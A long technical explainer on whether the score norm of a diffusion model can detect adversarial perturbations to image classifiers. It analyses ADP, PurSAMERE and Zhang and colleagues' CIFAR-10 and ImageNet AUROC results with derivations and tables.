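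The norm also discards the direction of the score. Along the perturbation's direction, the shift at this noise level is still about ten standard deviations. The norm adds up the squared noise in all 3,072 directions, although only one carries the signal, which reduces the shift to 1.3 standard deviations. Noise can therefore make a perturbation hard to detect from the score norm at levels far too low to erase the perturbation.

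The example assumes that the network gives the exact score and receives the true noise level. It also assumes that the perturbation uses its whole budget and points away from the natural images, because any part that lies along their surface adds little to the shift. An attacker who uses half the budget cuts the shift to a quarter.

The assumption that natural images vary little matters most. Zhang and colleagues analysed the opposite extreme, in which natural images form a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σₓ in every direction. In that case, σₓ² + σ² replaces σ² in the formula, so natural variation hides the perturbation just as added noise does. With σₓ = 0.25, the shift cannot exceed 0.6, however little noise one adds. Real photographs fall between these extremes because they vary a lot in brightness and broad shapes but much less in fine detail. The norms Zhang and colleagues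 measured on ImageNet overlapped heavily, so the table is best read as an optimistic limit.

### The score of the raw image

Some methods give the network the image without added noise, along with a small noise level that they choose. If we ignore the image's own variation, a natural image in the Gaussian example would then have a score of zero and a perturbed one would have a score of length ‖δ‖/σ², which would separate the two perfectly. But that variation matters more here because there is no random noise to outweigh it.

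Tweedie's formula shows what the norm measures in this case. If D(x) is the network's denoised version of x, then

‖s(x, σ)‖ = ‖D(x) − x‖ / σ²

The norm is the size of the change the network would make to the image, divided by σ². A denoiser can't fully distinguish fine texture, such as grass, fur or film grain, from noise, so it removes some of both. Removing texture that typically shifts each pixel value by 8 brightness levels adds as much to the norm as a full-budget perturbation.

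Texture is harder to correct for than added noise. In the Gaussian example, the noise gives every natural image the same norm to within about 1%. Texture varies from image to image, so a perturbed photograph of a clear sky can have a smaller norm than an untouched photograph of a lawn. To correct for this, a defender would need to know how much texture the clean image had, but has only the input.

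A raw image also differs from the images the network was trained on at that noise level. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) points out that the lengths of random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions concentrate around σ√d. At σ = 0.05, nearly all noised CIFAR-10 training images therefore lie about 2.8 from their clean originals. A raw image with a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 is at most 1.74 from its original, and an untouched image is at distance zero. The network has to extrapolate to both, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates well.

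### High density and typicality

It is not obvious that natural images have high density. If they fill only a thin surface, their density has to be defined within that surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) argues that it is meaningless to compare the values or scores of such a density with those of a density over the full space. Adding noise to the images avoids this problem.

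A point can have high density and still be atypical. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where it is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at an ordinary sample. Yet the samples lie in a thin shell about 55 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, because the shell contains so much more volume. This region is called the typical set. The score norm at any point of this Gaussian equals the point's distance from the centre, so it is near 55 for ordinary samples and zero at the centre. A detector that treated every small norm as safe would accept the centre, although random sampling would practically never produce it.

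For photographs, the nearest equivalent of the centre is a picture with unusually little detail. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of a single uniform colour. The flow's area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) was 30.9%, with natural images as the positive class. For equal numbers of both kinds of image, chance gives about 50% and the lowest possible value is about 30.7%, so the flow rated almost every single-colour image as more probable than almost every photograph.

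That experiment measured density, but blank images should also have small score norms, since a good denoiser would leave them nearly unchanged. A perturbation that smoothed away some natural texture could therefore lower an image's norm. Elflein also describes earlier work that tests whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. A similar test on the score norm would flag unusually small values as well as unusually large ones.

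### Perturbations that raise the density

The evidence suggests that a perturbation makes an image less probable under a generative model that the attacker ignores. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) tested this with PixelCNN, which computes an image's probability by predicting its pixels one after another. CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, had significantly lower likelihoods than natural images. But when the attack optimised for both misclassification and high likelihood, it produced adversarial images with higher likelihoods than the originals.

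Some attacks raise the density without aiming to, if the density comes from the classifier itself. A classifier computes a number fₖ(x), called a logit, for each class k, and the largest logit decides the label. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, use these numbers to define an energy,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

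and treat exp(−E(x)) as a density, apart from a normalizing constant. Low energy then means high density. The usual classification loss for an image with correct label y is

loss = −f_y(x) − E(x)

An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, can increase this loss by lowering the correct logit or by lowering the energy, and PGD does both. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 5 and 0, and an attack changes them to −5 and 20. The predicted label is now wrong, and the energy has fallen from about −5 to −20, so the density the network assigns to the image has risen by a factor of about three million. A targeted attack instead reduces the loss for one chosen wrong label, so it tends to raise the energy.

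Mirza and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Untargeted ℓ∞ PGD drastically lowered the energy, while targeted Auto-PGD raised it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which manipulates the gap between logits, produced images whose energies completely overlapped those of natural images. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023) had already reported that untargeted adversarial images are very likely under the classifier's implied density. A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), compared ten attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and again found that the shift in energy depends on the attack.

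Training the classifier as a density model does not necessarily solve the problem. Elflein trained a network on CIFAR-10 to model both the labels and the density of the images, then tried to detect attacks from the density. Against ℓ∞ PGD, the AUC-PR was about 34% at each of three budgets. This is close to the lowest possible value and means the network assigned most of the attacked images a higher density than the real ones. The one-step attack was easy to detect at the same budgets, with an AUC-PR of 95% to 100%. Against ℓ2 PGD, the results ranged from 52% to 71%. The ℓ∞ budgets started at 0.3, several times the usual 8/255, so these numbers don't carry over directly to standard tests.

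These results are strong evidence against reading a density from the classifier under attack, but weaker evidence against using a separately trained diffusion model, for which the PixelCNN experiment is a closer comparison. Mirza and colleagues stress that the attacked images are more likely only under the density read from the classifier, and that such attacks are known to move images off the surface where natural images lie. Density and score norm can also change independently, since an image can move to a point where the density is higher but the slope is steeper.

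### Flat points and false zeros

A small score norm means only that the log density is nearly flat at that point. The true score is zero at a peak, but also at the bottom of a valley and at a saddle point, where the density rises in some directions and falls in others. For two equal clusters on a line, centred at −2 and 2 and each with a standard deviation of 1, the score is zero halfway between them, although the density there is only about a quarter of its peak value. Approximation errors can also make a trained network output a score of zero where the true score is not zero.

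Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, raised this objection in February 2026 against purifiers that, like the one by Yoon and colleagues, follow the score until it vanishes. Their own method minimises the expected reconstruction error,

R(x; σ) = average over z of ‖z + σ s(x + σz, σ)‖²

Apart from scaling and averaging, this is the plain loss of ScoreOpt, which measures how badly the network predicts the noise added to an image. To see how R relates to the score norm, expand the square and approximate s(x + σz) by s(x) plus its rate of change times σz. Averaging over z leaves, for small σ,

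R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ² ‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² tr(∇s(x))

The first term is the same for all images, and the second is the squared score norm. The trace in the last term sums the curvature of the log density over all directions, so it is negative at a peak and positive at the bottom of a valley. In the example with two clusters, the score norm is zero at both the midpoint and the peaks. The last term is 6σ² at the midpoint and about −2σ² at the peaks, so minimising R favours the peaks.

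The curvature term is a sum, so it can be negative at a saddle point if the density curves downwards in enough directions. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee a peak. This seems a real limitation for images because their density falls off steeply in most directions, so the sum at a saddle between two plausible images may be almost as negative as at a peak. A theorem shows that the minimiser of R approaches a peak exponentially fast as σ shrinks, but it assumes that the score network is piecewise linear and that the region around the peak is strongly concave.

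PurSAMERE deals with false zeros through sharpness-aware minimization, a technique originally used for training networks. The idea is that errors in the network tend to create narrow dips in R, whereas genuine minima are broader. Starting from the input image, the method works through 232 noise levels from high to low and does the following at each:

1. Move a distance of 1.5 in the direction that increases R fastest.
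2. Compute the gradient of R at that worse point.
3. Return to the starting point of the step and use that gradient to move downhill.
4. If the image has strayed too far from the input, bring it back within the search radius.

Each estimate of R uses four noise samples from fixed random seeds, so the same input always gives the same output and an attacker gains nothing by averaging over runs. Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on purified images. They reported the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

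| Search radius (ℓ2) | Standard accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA, 20 steps, seeds known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3.0 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The clean image is always within 1.74 of the attacked one, so even the smallest search radius includes it. Robust accuracy still rose as the radius grew. The method evidently doesn't need to recover the original image to succeed, which fits its aim of finding a nearby peak.

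With 200 attack steps on 1,000 test images, PurSAMERE kept 67.9% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 66.9% against ℓ1 and 63.9% against ℓ2. Hoang and colleagues cite 39.2% as the best earlier result for a diffusion purifier whose random numbers the attacker knows. The gain can't be credited to the curvature term alone, because training on purified images and the search for broad minima may have contributed too.

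The attack was also fairly weak, because BPDA replaced all 232 steps with the identity function when computing gradients. More accurate gradients greatly reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy and could well do the same to PurSAMERE's.

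## How was the score norm used to stop purification and to flag inputs?

In 2021, a year before DiffPure, Yoon and colleagues built the score norm into a purifier called Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP). The printed algorithm ends cleaning once the norm falls below a stopping threshold of 0.001. An optional first stage treats any image whose norm exceeds a detection threshold of 25 as attacked and adds more noise to it than to other images. The stopping threshold probably had little or no effect, because ADP ran for about ten steps at most, far too few for the norm to fall that low. The detection threshold improved some results and worsened others.

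### The ADP procedure

Earlier purifiers of this type learned a function that assigns an energy to each image, then followed its gradient with Langevin dynamics, typically for more than 1,000 steps. Yoon and colleagues reasoned that because purification is a kind of denoising, a network trained to denoise should purify images faster than one trained to model probabilities.

Their score network, NCSNv2, is a later version of the one Song and Ermon introduced. They trained it on CIFAR-10 at 232 noise levels, with standard deviations from 50 down to 0.0085 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The lowest level is about two brightness levels out of 255. Because dividing the network's output s(x) by σ gives the score, the training loss with the weights that Yoon and colleagues chose takes the same form at every noise level:

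½ ‖s(x + σz) + z‖²

The network therefore learns to output −z, which is the added noise divided by its strength σ, with the sign reversed. For a noised CIFAR-10 image, this output should have a length of about 55 whether the noise is faint or heavy. ADP applies both of its thresholds to this output, without dividing it by σ again.

ADP handles an input as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
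2. Move the image repeatedly along the network's output, x ← x + α s(x), without adding any further noise.
3. Do this ten times with different initial noise, and average the class probabilities that the classifier gives for the ten results.

The noise masks the perturbation and is also meant to make the input resemble the images the network was trained on. Its strength is the median distance between pairs of images divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, a rule of thumb for kernel methods. For CIFAR-10 this gives 0.25, or 64 brightness levels, compared with 41 for DiffPure.

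Langevin dynamics adds fresh noise at every step. Yoon and colleagues left out this noise because accuracy then improved much faster, although they acknowledge that nothing guarantees convergence. In their slides, they call the result "deterministic short-run updates". Averaging over several runs compensates for the randomness of the first step. Accuracy under attack rose with the number of runs up to ten, then levelled off.

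Averaging over Gaussian noise also makes ADP a form of randomized smoothing, a technique that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The predicted label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities, over the noise, of the two most likely labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.32. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and a guarantee that far out would require the wrong label to appear in no more than about two of every trillion noise draws. The guarantee is real, but it has almost no bearing on the ℓ∞ attacks in the main experiments.

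### The adaptive step size

The step size α matters because steps that are too short leave noise behind and steps that are too long overshoot. Yoon and colleagues derived a rule for choosing it during purification. Under their Gaussian assumption, with centre μ and standard deviation σₜ, the network's output near the current image is

s(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/σₜ

A step of size α then changes the output to

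s(x + α s(x)) ≈ (1 − α/σₜ) · s(x)

For each step to shorten the output by a fraction λ, the step size should be α = λσₜ. Yoon and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in all experiments, so each step should remove 5% of the remaining distance to μ.

The local σₜ is unknown, but a tiny trial step reveals it. Let x′ = x + h s(x), with h = 0.00001. By the same formula s(x′) ≈ (1 − h/σₜ) s(x). Taking the dot product of both sides with s(x) and solving for σₜ gives

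α = λσₜ ≈ λh / (1 − s(x) · s(x′) / ‖s(x)‖²)

ADP takes a long step if the score network's output hardly changes over the trial step, which suggests that the centre is far away, and a short step if the output shrinks quickly. Each update needs two passes through the network, one at x and one at x′.

The formula's Gaussian assumption creates a weakness near the bottom of a valley in the log density. There, the score gets longer as the image moves in the score's direction, so the dot product exceeds ‖s(x)‖², α becomes negative, and the image moves back towards the false zero at the bottom. Yoon and colleagues also found that adaptive steps worked poorly without added noise, and used a hand-tuned schedule for that version. Perhaps raw images fit the Gaussian assumption less well than noised ones.

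### What ended a purification run

Yoon and colleagues give two different stopping rules. In the text, purification may stop early when the step size α falls below a threshold, but the printed algorithm tests the norm ‖s(x)‖ instead. The experiments used a threshold of 0.001, which would mean very different things under the two rules.

Under the text's rule, α = 0.001 corresponds to σₜ = 0.02, or about five brightness levels of remaining noise, which is a sensible place to stop. Under the algorithm's rule, the network's output would have to shrink from a length of about 55, which it learns to give for noised images, to 0.001. The detection threshold, meant to separate natural images from attacked ones, is 25,000 times higher than that, so even an untouched photograph would probably not meet the algorithm's stopping rule.

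The printed algorithm may contain a slip. It has at least one other, because it computes the step size from an image it has not yet produced. But when Yoon and colleagues describe an attack that also lowers the score norm, they say an image with a low norm would escape purification, which fits the algorithm better than the text.

Under the Gaussian model, a rule based on the norm would need about 200 steps if the norm falls by 5% a step from 25 to 0.001, and about 15 more if it starts from 55. A rule based on the step size would need about 50 steps if the step size falls by 5% a step from 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to below 0.001. The two don't fall together, however. If σₜ is fixed, the norm falls while the step size stays the same, and the reverse happens if σₜ shrinks along with the remaining noise.

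ADP ran for far fewer steps than either rule would need. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) gives ten steps and ten runs as the settings used in practice. That comes to 200 passes through the score network per image, and in the paper's tests ADP took 176 times as long as the classifier alone. Lee and Kim give up to eight steps. Yoon and colleagues themselves list a ten-step schedule for a variant with fixed step sizes. If each step brought a 5% reduction, ten steps would lower a norm of 55 only to about 33, and would lower a step size of 0.0125 only to about 0.0075.

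So the step limit, not the score norm, almost certainly ended the runs, although the words "up to" mean that the step-size rule may have ended a few early. The objection about false zeros therefore applies more to ADP's design than to how it was run.

The 5% model also can't accurately describe those ten steps. It would leave 60% of the added noise, a standard deviation of 0.15 or 38 brightness levels, in the image that reaches the classifier. Ordinary classifiers perform badly on noisy images, and the one Yoon and colleagues used got only 32.9% of images right in a standard test with Gaussian noise. Yet Croce and colleagues measured 86.9% standard accuracy for ADP, so the real steps must have been longer than those in the model.

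The network's training may explain this. It learns to produce outputs of the same length whether the noise is strong or weak, so the output should hardly shrink as the noise disappears. The norm then changes little after the trial step, so the formula overestimates σₜ and ADP takes longer steps. Ten steps averaging 0.025, twice the model's first step, would remove all the noise. If this is right, ADP worked quickly because its Gaussian assumption was wrong, and the norm of this network's output was a poor measure of progress.

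### The original results

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier that had no adversarial training. Standard accuracy was 86.14%, compared with 95.80% for the classifier alone. Robust accuracy was 70.01% under a 40-step BPDA attack with EOT. The best purifier based on long Langevin runs used 1,500 iterations per image and reached 54.90% under a similar attack. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 64.08%.

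Some results in the same paper suggested that 70% was too high. Robust accuracy fell as the attack used more noise draws per step, from 76.46% with one draw to 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50, and it was still falling at 50. Without added noise, ADP's robust accuracy was 76.87% under BPDA but 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by querying the system with small random changes to the input. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who can only send queries, so BPDA's gradients must have been misleading. Adding noise raised robust accuracy under SPSA to 80.80%. Later tests with gradients computed through the whole purifier put ADP's robust accuracy at about 33% to 34%.

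### Choosing the noise with the score norm

ADP loses ten points of accuracy on natural images, mostly because of the added noise. Yoon and colleagues varied the noise and reported the following accuracies.

| Added noise σ | Standard accuracy | BPDA with EOT | PGD on the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 6.08% | 66.94% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 41.06% | 87.13% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 57.73% | 86.34% |
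| 0.25 | 86.14% | 70.01% | 83.93% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 69.67% | 75.80% |

No single noise level suits both natural and attacked images. The best level also depends on the attack. Noise of 0.10 was best against an attacker who ignores the purifier, but it left only 41.06% accuracy against BPDA.

Yoon and colleagues proposed choosing the noise level for each image. Before adding any noise, they compute the score norm ‖s(x)‖ of the raw input. If it is above 25, they treat the image as attacked and add the full noise of 0.25. Otherwise they add 0.05. They used the same threshold for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The system is a detector only in a limited sense, because it never refuses an image. A natural image with a high norm still goes through ordinary ADP, which does less harm than refusing it would.

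Missing an attacked image is much worse than adding unnecessary noise to a natural one. With noise of 0.05, robust accuracy under BPDA was 6.08%, so a missed image would have little chance of being labelled correctly. A cautious operator would therefore set the threshold low and accept some false alarms.

With the rule, standard accuracy rose from 86.14% to 95.74%, while robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT went from 70.01% to 69.85%. Taken at face value, these results show that the rule removes nearly all of the accuracy loss that purification causes on natural images and keeps the protection against attacks. They also suggest that the score norm separated natural from attacked images very well in this test. If as many as 5% of attacked images had fallen below the threshold and then done as badly as the first row of the table suggests, robust accuracy would have dropped by about three points.

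However, 95.74% doesn't fit the rule as described. Adding noise of 0.05 to every natural image gave 93.35%, and the rule can't easily beat that, because the only natural images it treats differently are those that receive more noise. The 95.74% is almost the same as the bare classifier's 95.80%. Yoon and colleagues say elsewhere that the gain comes from detection, which avoids unnecessary purification of natural images. Most likely, images with a norm below 25 went straight to the classifier in this experiment. If so, the figures imply that only about 0.6% of natural images were above the threshold. The rule as written should give a standard accuracy of around 93%, still a gain of seven points.

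Good separation is plausible for this attack because PGD-type attacks change many pixel values by the full budget of eight brightness levels, and the result can look like faint noise. The network was trained on noise as weak as two levels and learned to give it an output of length 55, so its output for an image with recognisable noise should be well above the threshold of 25. The good result may depend on this resemblance to noise. All the CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8/255, so they don't show how often the threshold would miss smaller perturbations.

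### Blurred and foggy images

Yoon and colleagues also tried the rule on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of ordinary damage, each at five strengths. The damage doesn't come from an attacker, but the test shows what else affects the score norm. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its last row is for a version of ADP that adds no noise before following the score.

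| System | All types | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 71.89 | 42.37 | 72.74 | 86.23 | 78.83 |
| ADP, full noise for all images | 77.45 | 84.68 | 75.52 | 77.98 | 73.42 |
| ADP, noise set by the score norm | 78.96 | 84.57 | 71.76 | 84.34 | 76.60 |
| ADP, no added noise | 80.49 | 84.58 | 73.12 | 86.39 | 78.89 |

The rule raised average accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on blurred images by almost four. Accuracy fell most, from 66.19% to 58.68%, on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass.

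Yoon and colleagues don't report the norms, but these differences indicate which images had norms above 25. On images with Gaussian noise, accuracy was 84.86% with the rule and 84.87% when every image got full noise, so the rule must have flagged nearly all of them. On blurred images the two versions gave clearly different results, so many of those images must have had norms below 25.

This makes sense if the score norm mainly reflects fine, noise-like variation, which noise adds and blur removes. A badly blurred photograph is further from sharp natural images than the original was, but its norm may well be smaller. The last row of the table supports this. Without added noise, ADP doubled accuracy on noisy images but barely changed it on the other three groups, as expected if the score at those images is small. A low norm is therefore weak evidence that an image is undamaged.

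The rule's largest gain was on foggy images, where accuracy rose from 62.99% to 76.47%, and it also had little to do with detecting attacks. Fog reduces contrast, and heavy noise easily hides what is left, so these images benefit from lighter noise. The classifier alone did better, at 87.94%. Overall, ADP without added noise beat the rule by 1.5 points, so the simplest choice for ordinary damage was to leave out the noise.

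For three of the four kinds of blur, the rule did worse than both the bare classifier and ADP with full noise. On defocus blur, for example, accuracy was 78.58% with the rule, 82.67% with the classifier alone and 81.54% with full noise. Light noise seems to work worse on blurred images than either full noise or no purification. ADP with a fixed noise level of 0.10 did even worse than the rule on defocus blur, at 74.82%. Perhaps heavy noise hides the blur and makes the network redraw the detail, while light noise leaves the blur in place and the network smooths the image further. These results also suggest that images below the threshold received light noise in this experiment, unlike in the one that gave 95.74%.

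### The histograms

Yoon and colleagues base their case for detection on histograms of the score norm, one for each of six attacks. Each histogram shows the share of images at different score norms, with separate curves for natural and adversarial images before and after one purification step. Four of the attacks, including PGD on the classifier and BPDA, aim only to cause misclassification. The other two are joint attacks, which also try to make the image look as if it needs no purification.

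Yoon and colleagues conclude from these plots that attacked images usually have higher norms than natural ones, except under the joint attacks, and call the norm "a good criterion" for detection. They report no AUROC, and no rate of missed attacks or false alarms at the threshold of 25. A histogram can show whether typical norms differ, but an operator needs to know how many images fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and small overlaps are hard to read from a plot. The accuracies with and without the rule are better evidence, but they cover only one attack, which was not designed to keep the norm low.

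The threshold of 25 is also specific to one score network. Another network, or the same one with its output divided by σ, would need a different value. Sun and colleagues later found that a single score norm is too sensitive to the noise level to separate natural from adversarial images completely.

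## Why was the score norm judged too weak to separate natural from adversarial images?

Two years after ADP, Zhang and colleagues tested the score norm as a detector and called it "useful but not effective enough", because its success depends on the timestep given to the network and because it measures only the score's length, not its direction. Their measurements support this verdict on ImageNet, where a detector based on a single norm missed many attacks, but not on the small images of CIFAR-10, where the same kind of detector was nearly perfect.

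### Overlapping norms on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues plotted the score norms of 200 randomly chosen natural and adversarial ImageNet images at timesteps from 0 to 50. At every timestep, most natural images had lower norms than the adversarial ones, but the two ranges overlapped considerably. Any detection threshold would therefore miss some adversarial images, flag some natural ones, or both.

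The plot shows an unusually hard case. Its adversarial images came from the one-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 1/255, which changes each pixel value by at most one brightness level. Zhang and colleagues measured the norm's AUROC against this attack as 0.565 at 1/255 but 0.983 at 4/255, so a plot for the larger budget would have shown far less overlap.

The score norm had an AUROC of 0.565, which means that in random pairs of one natural and one adversarial image, the adversarial image had the higher norm only about 57% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that most natural images had lower norms, unless it means lower than those of their own attacked versions. A detector can't make that comparison because it doesn't have the original image.

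### A detector based on one norm

The detector in these tests, S-N (score norm), gives the raw image to a pretrained diffusion model with a fixed timestep, 5 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. A larger output norm marks the image as more likely to be adversarial. Each AUROC compares 500 natural images with 500 adversarial ones. The table shows results for a budget of 4/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats the fast gradient sign step, and MIM adds momentum to BIM, so successive steps tend to point in similar directions.

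| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1.0000 | 0.9828 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9995 | 0.9151 |
| MIM | 0.9993 | 0.9087 |
| PGD | 0.9998 | 0.8974 |
| BIM | 0.9961 | 0.7208 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.0000 | 0.9505 |
| Fast gradient sign, ℓ2 | 0.9885 | 0.8830 |
| BIM, ℓ2 | 0.9674 | 0.6762 |

Zhang and colleagues give 4/255 as the ℓ2 budget too. If that were the perturbation's total length, a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value would change by less than a tenth of a brightness level, so they presumably scaled the budget up with the size of the image.

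The CIFAR-10 results support Yoon and colleagues, who had looked only at that dataset and at a budget twice as large. "Weak" fairly describes only the ImageNet results or those for very small perturbations. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was still 0.968 for PGD but fell to 0.856 for ℓ2 BIM. At 1/255 on ImageNet, it was between 0.52 and 0.57 for all twelve attacks tested. With 500 images of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, so some of these results are indistinguishable from guessing.

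On ImageNet, S-N probably detected PGD largely because of the random noise PGD adds before its first step. PGD and BIM both took five steps, each a fifth of the budget, but PGD starts from a random point within the budget and BIM starts from the unmodified image. The AUROC was 0.90 for PGD and 0.72 for BIM, and 0.95 and 0.68 for their ℓ2 versions. If the attacks differed only in their starting point, the random start explains these gaps, although the noise does nothing by itself to fool the classifier.

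The other attacks fit the same explanation. BIM moves a pixel value by the full budget only if all five steps go in the same direction. MIM's momentum makes this more common, and S-N detected MIM much better than BIM. The one-step attack, which moves practically every value by the full budget, was the easiest to detect. S-N seems to detect attacks better when they make more noise-like change to the image, but an attack can succeed with little such change.

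It is less clear why ImageNet was so much harder. In the simple Gaussian model, where only added noise obscures the signal, larger images should make detection easier because the noise averages out over more values. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which should make the signal seven times as strong relative to the noise. But S-N adds no noise. Variation between natural images, in texture or focus for example, obscures its signal instead, and this variation doesn't average out within one image.

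Image size may not be the whole explanation, since the two datasets also had different diffusion models and classifiers. The classifier seems to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, S-N's AUROC was about as low as before (0.733 for BIM and 0.656 for ℓ2 BIM).

Three older detectors, which look for unusual activations inside the classifier, all reached AUROCs of about 0.98 against BIM on ImageNet after training on examples of that attack. When the attacker crafted the images on a different network, a ResNet-101, their AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.77, while the score norm's fell only slightly, from 0.721 to 0.717. The norm is useful because it needs neither examples of attacks nor access to the classifier.

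All of these figures are for attackers who did not try to evade the detector. The attacks also ran for only five steps, and a longer attack might leave a different pattern. These conditions favoured S-N, but it still performed poorly on ImageNet.

### Dependence on the timestep

Zhang and colleagues also varied the timestep, using the one-step ℓ2 attack at 4/255. The second column of the table gives the approximate standard deviation of the noise the network was trained on at each timestep, in brightness levels out of 255.

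| Timestep | Expected noise | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.951 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.979 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.989 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.986 | 0.853 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 0.977 | 0.883 |
| 50 | 22 | 0.759 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.622 | 0.596 |

On ImageNet, the AUROC of S-N rose from chance to 0.88 and fell most of the way back to chance within 100 of the 1,000 timesteps. On CIFAR-10, it was above 0.95 at every timestep tested up to 20, then declined to 0.51 at timestep 1,000. Timestep 5, the best for CIFAR-10, gives an AUROC of only 0.717 on ImageNet, so the best setting doesn't transfer between the datasets.

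S-N used the best timestep for each dataset in all the other experiments, which gave it an advantage. A defender who has to choose a timestep before seeing any attacks could easily do worse. But the best timestep for this one attack may not be the best for BIM, so a different choice might have improved S-N's lowest results.

The score norm is sensitive to the timestep in two ways. It falls as the noise level rises, but this doesn't affect the AUROC, and rescaling can correct it. Zhang and colleagues did this in their plot by dividing the norms at each timestep by the largest one. More seriously, the table shows that the ranking of the images also changes with the timestep, which rescaling can't correct.

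In their slides, Zhang and colleagues explain why no single timestep works well. A good detector needs the perturbation to shift the score a long way and the scores of natural images to vary little, but both the shift and the variation decrease as the timestep increases. They derive this from the Gaussian model mentioned earlier, in which natural images have the same standard deviation σₓ in every direction. The variance of a noised image in each direction is then

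v = ᾱₜσₓ² + (1 − ᾱₜ)

A perturbation δ shifts the score by ‖δ‖/v, and natural scores have a standard deviation of 1/√v in each direction, so the shift is ‖δ‖/√v standard deviations. When σₓ is below 1, v grows with the timestep and this ratio falls, so the smallest timestep should always be the best for separating natural from adversarial images.

That fits the decline after timestep 20 but not the rise before it. The model assumes an exact score and an image that contains the expected noise, whereas S-N uses a raw image. The rise more likely occurs because the network at timestep 1 is set to remove noise of about one brightness level, so it leaves stronger patterns in place as image detail. At timestep 100, it is set to remove so much noise that it strips most fine detail from every image, attacked or not. The norm would then be informative only in between, where the expected noise is roughly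 as strong as the perturbation.

*TASTE* (2026) found a similar dependence on the timestep in a different task, using a diffusion model's score to locate defects in photographs of manufactured objects. Small timesteps gave a fine-grained signal that was better for outlining the whole defect, while larger ones smoothed away moderate responses and highlighted only extreme deviations. *TASTE* therefore recommends choosing the timestep to suit the purpose. This is reasonable when the operator knows what kind of defect to look for, but an attacker can choose the perturbation after the defender has fixed the timestep.

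### What a length leaves out

The score of an ImageNet image is a vector of about 150,000 numbers. Its norm keeps only the vector's length and discards its direction, and Zhang and colleagues blame this loss for the poor ImageNet results.

Suppose an image has fine texture with a typical strength of 8 brightness levels, which the network treats as noise, and an attack adds an unrelated pattern of 4 levels. Because the patterns are unrelated, their combined strength is √(8² + 4²), or 8.9 levels, and the norm rises by 12%. If the attack adds only 1 level, the total is 8.06 and the norm rises by less than 1%. The plot of the 200 images used a 1-level attack, and its axis for the scaled norms runs from 0.85 to 1, a range in which a 1% rise is easy to miss.

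In this example, the attacked image and an untouched image with slightly more texture both have a norm of 8.9 levels. Their scores may point in very different directions, but the norm measures only their length. Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement that compares whole scores, which could tell such images apart. It detected attacks on ImageNet far better than S-N, but it also uses many timesteps and a trained comparison function, so the gain isn't due to direction alone.

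They also say the norm is weak because a single sample holds "insufficient information". This is somewhat misleading, because their replacement works from the same single image, and the noise it adds contains no information about whether someone has tampered with the image. The information is lost in the norm, which keeps very little of what the network's output contains.

### What the AUROC means for an operator

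An AUROC of 0.72 may sound respectable, but it corresponds to a detector that few people would deploy. To translate it, assume that the norms of natural and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie Δ standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For BIM on ImageNet, 0.7208 gives Δ = 0.83. A threshold that flags 5% of natural images lies 1.64 standard deviations above their centre. This is 0.82 above the centre of the adversarial images, and only 21% of them exceed it. The same calculation for other results gives the following shares of attacks caught.

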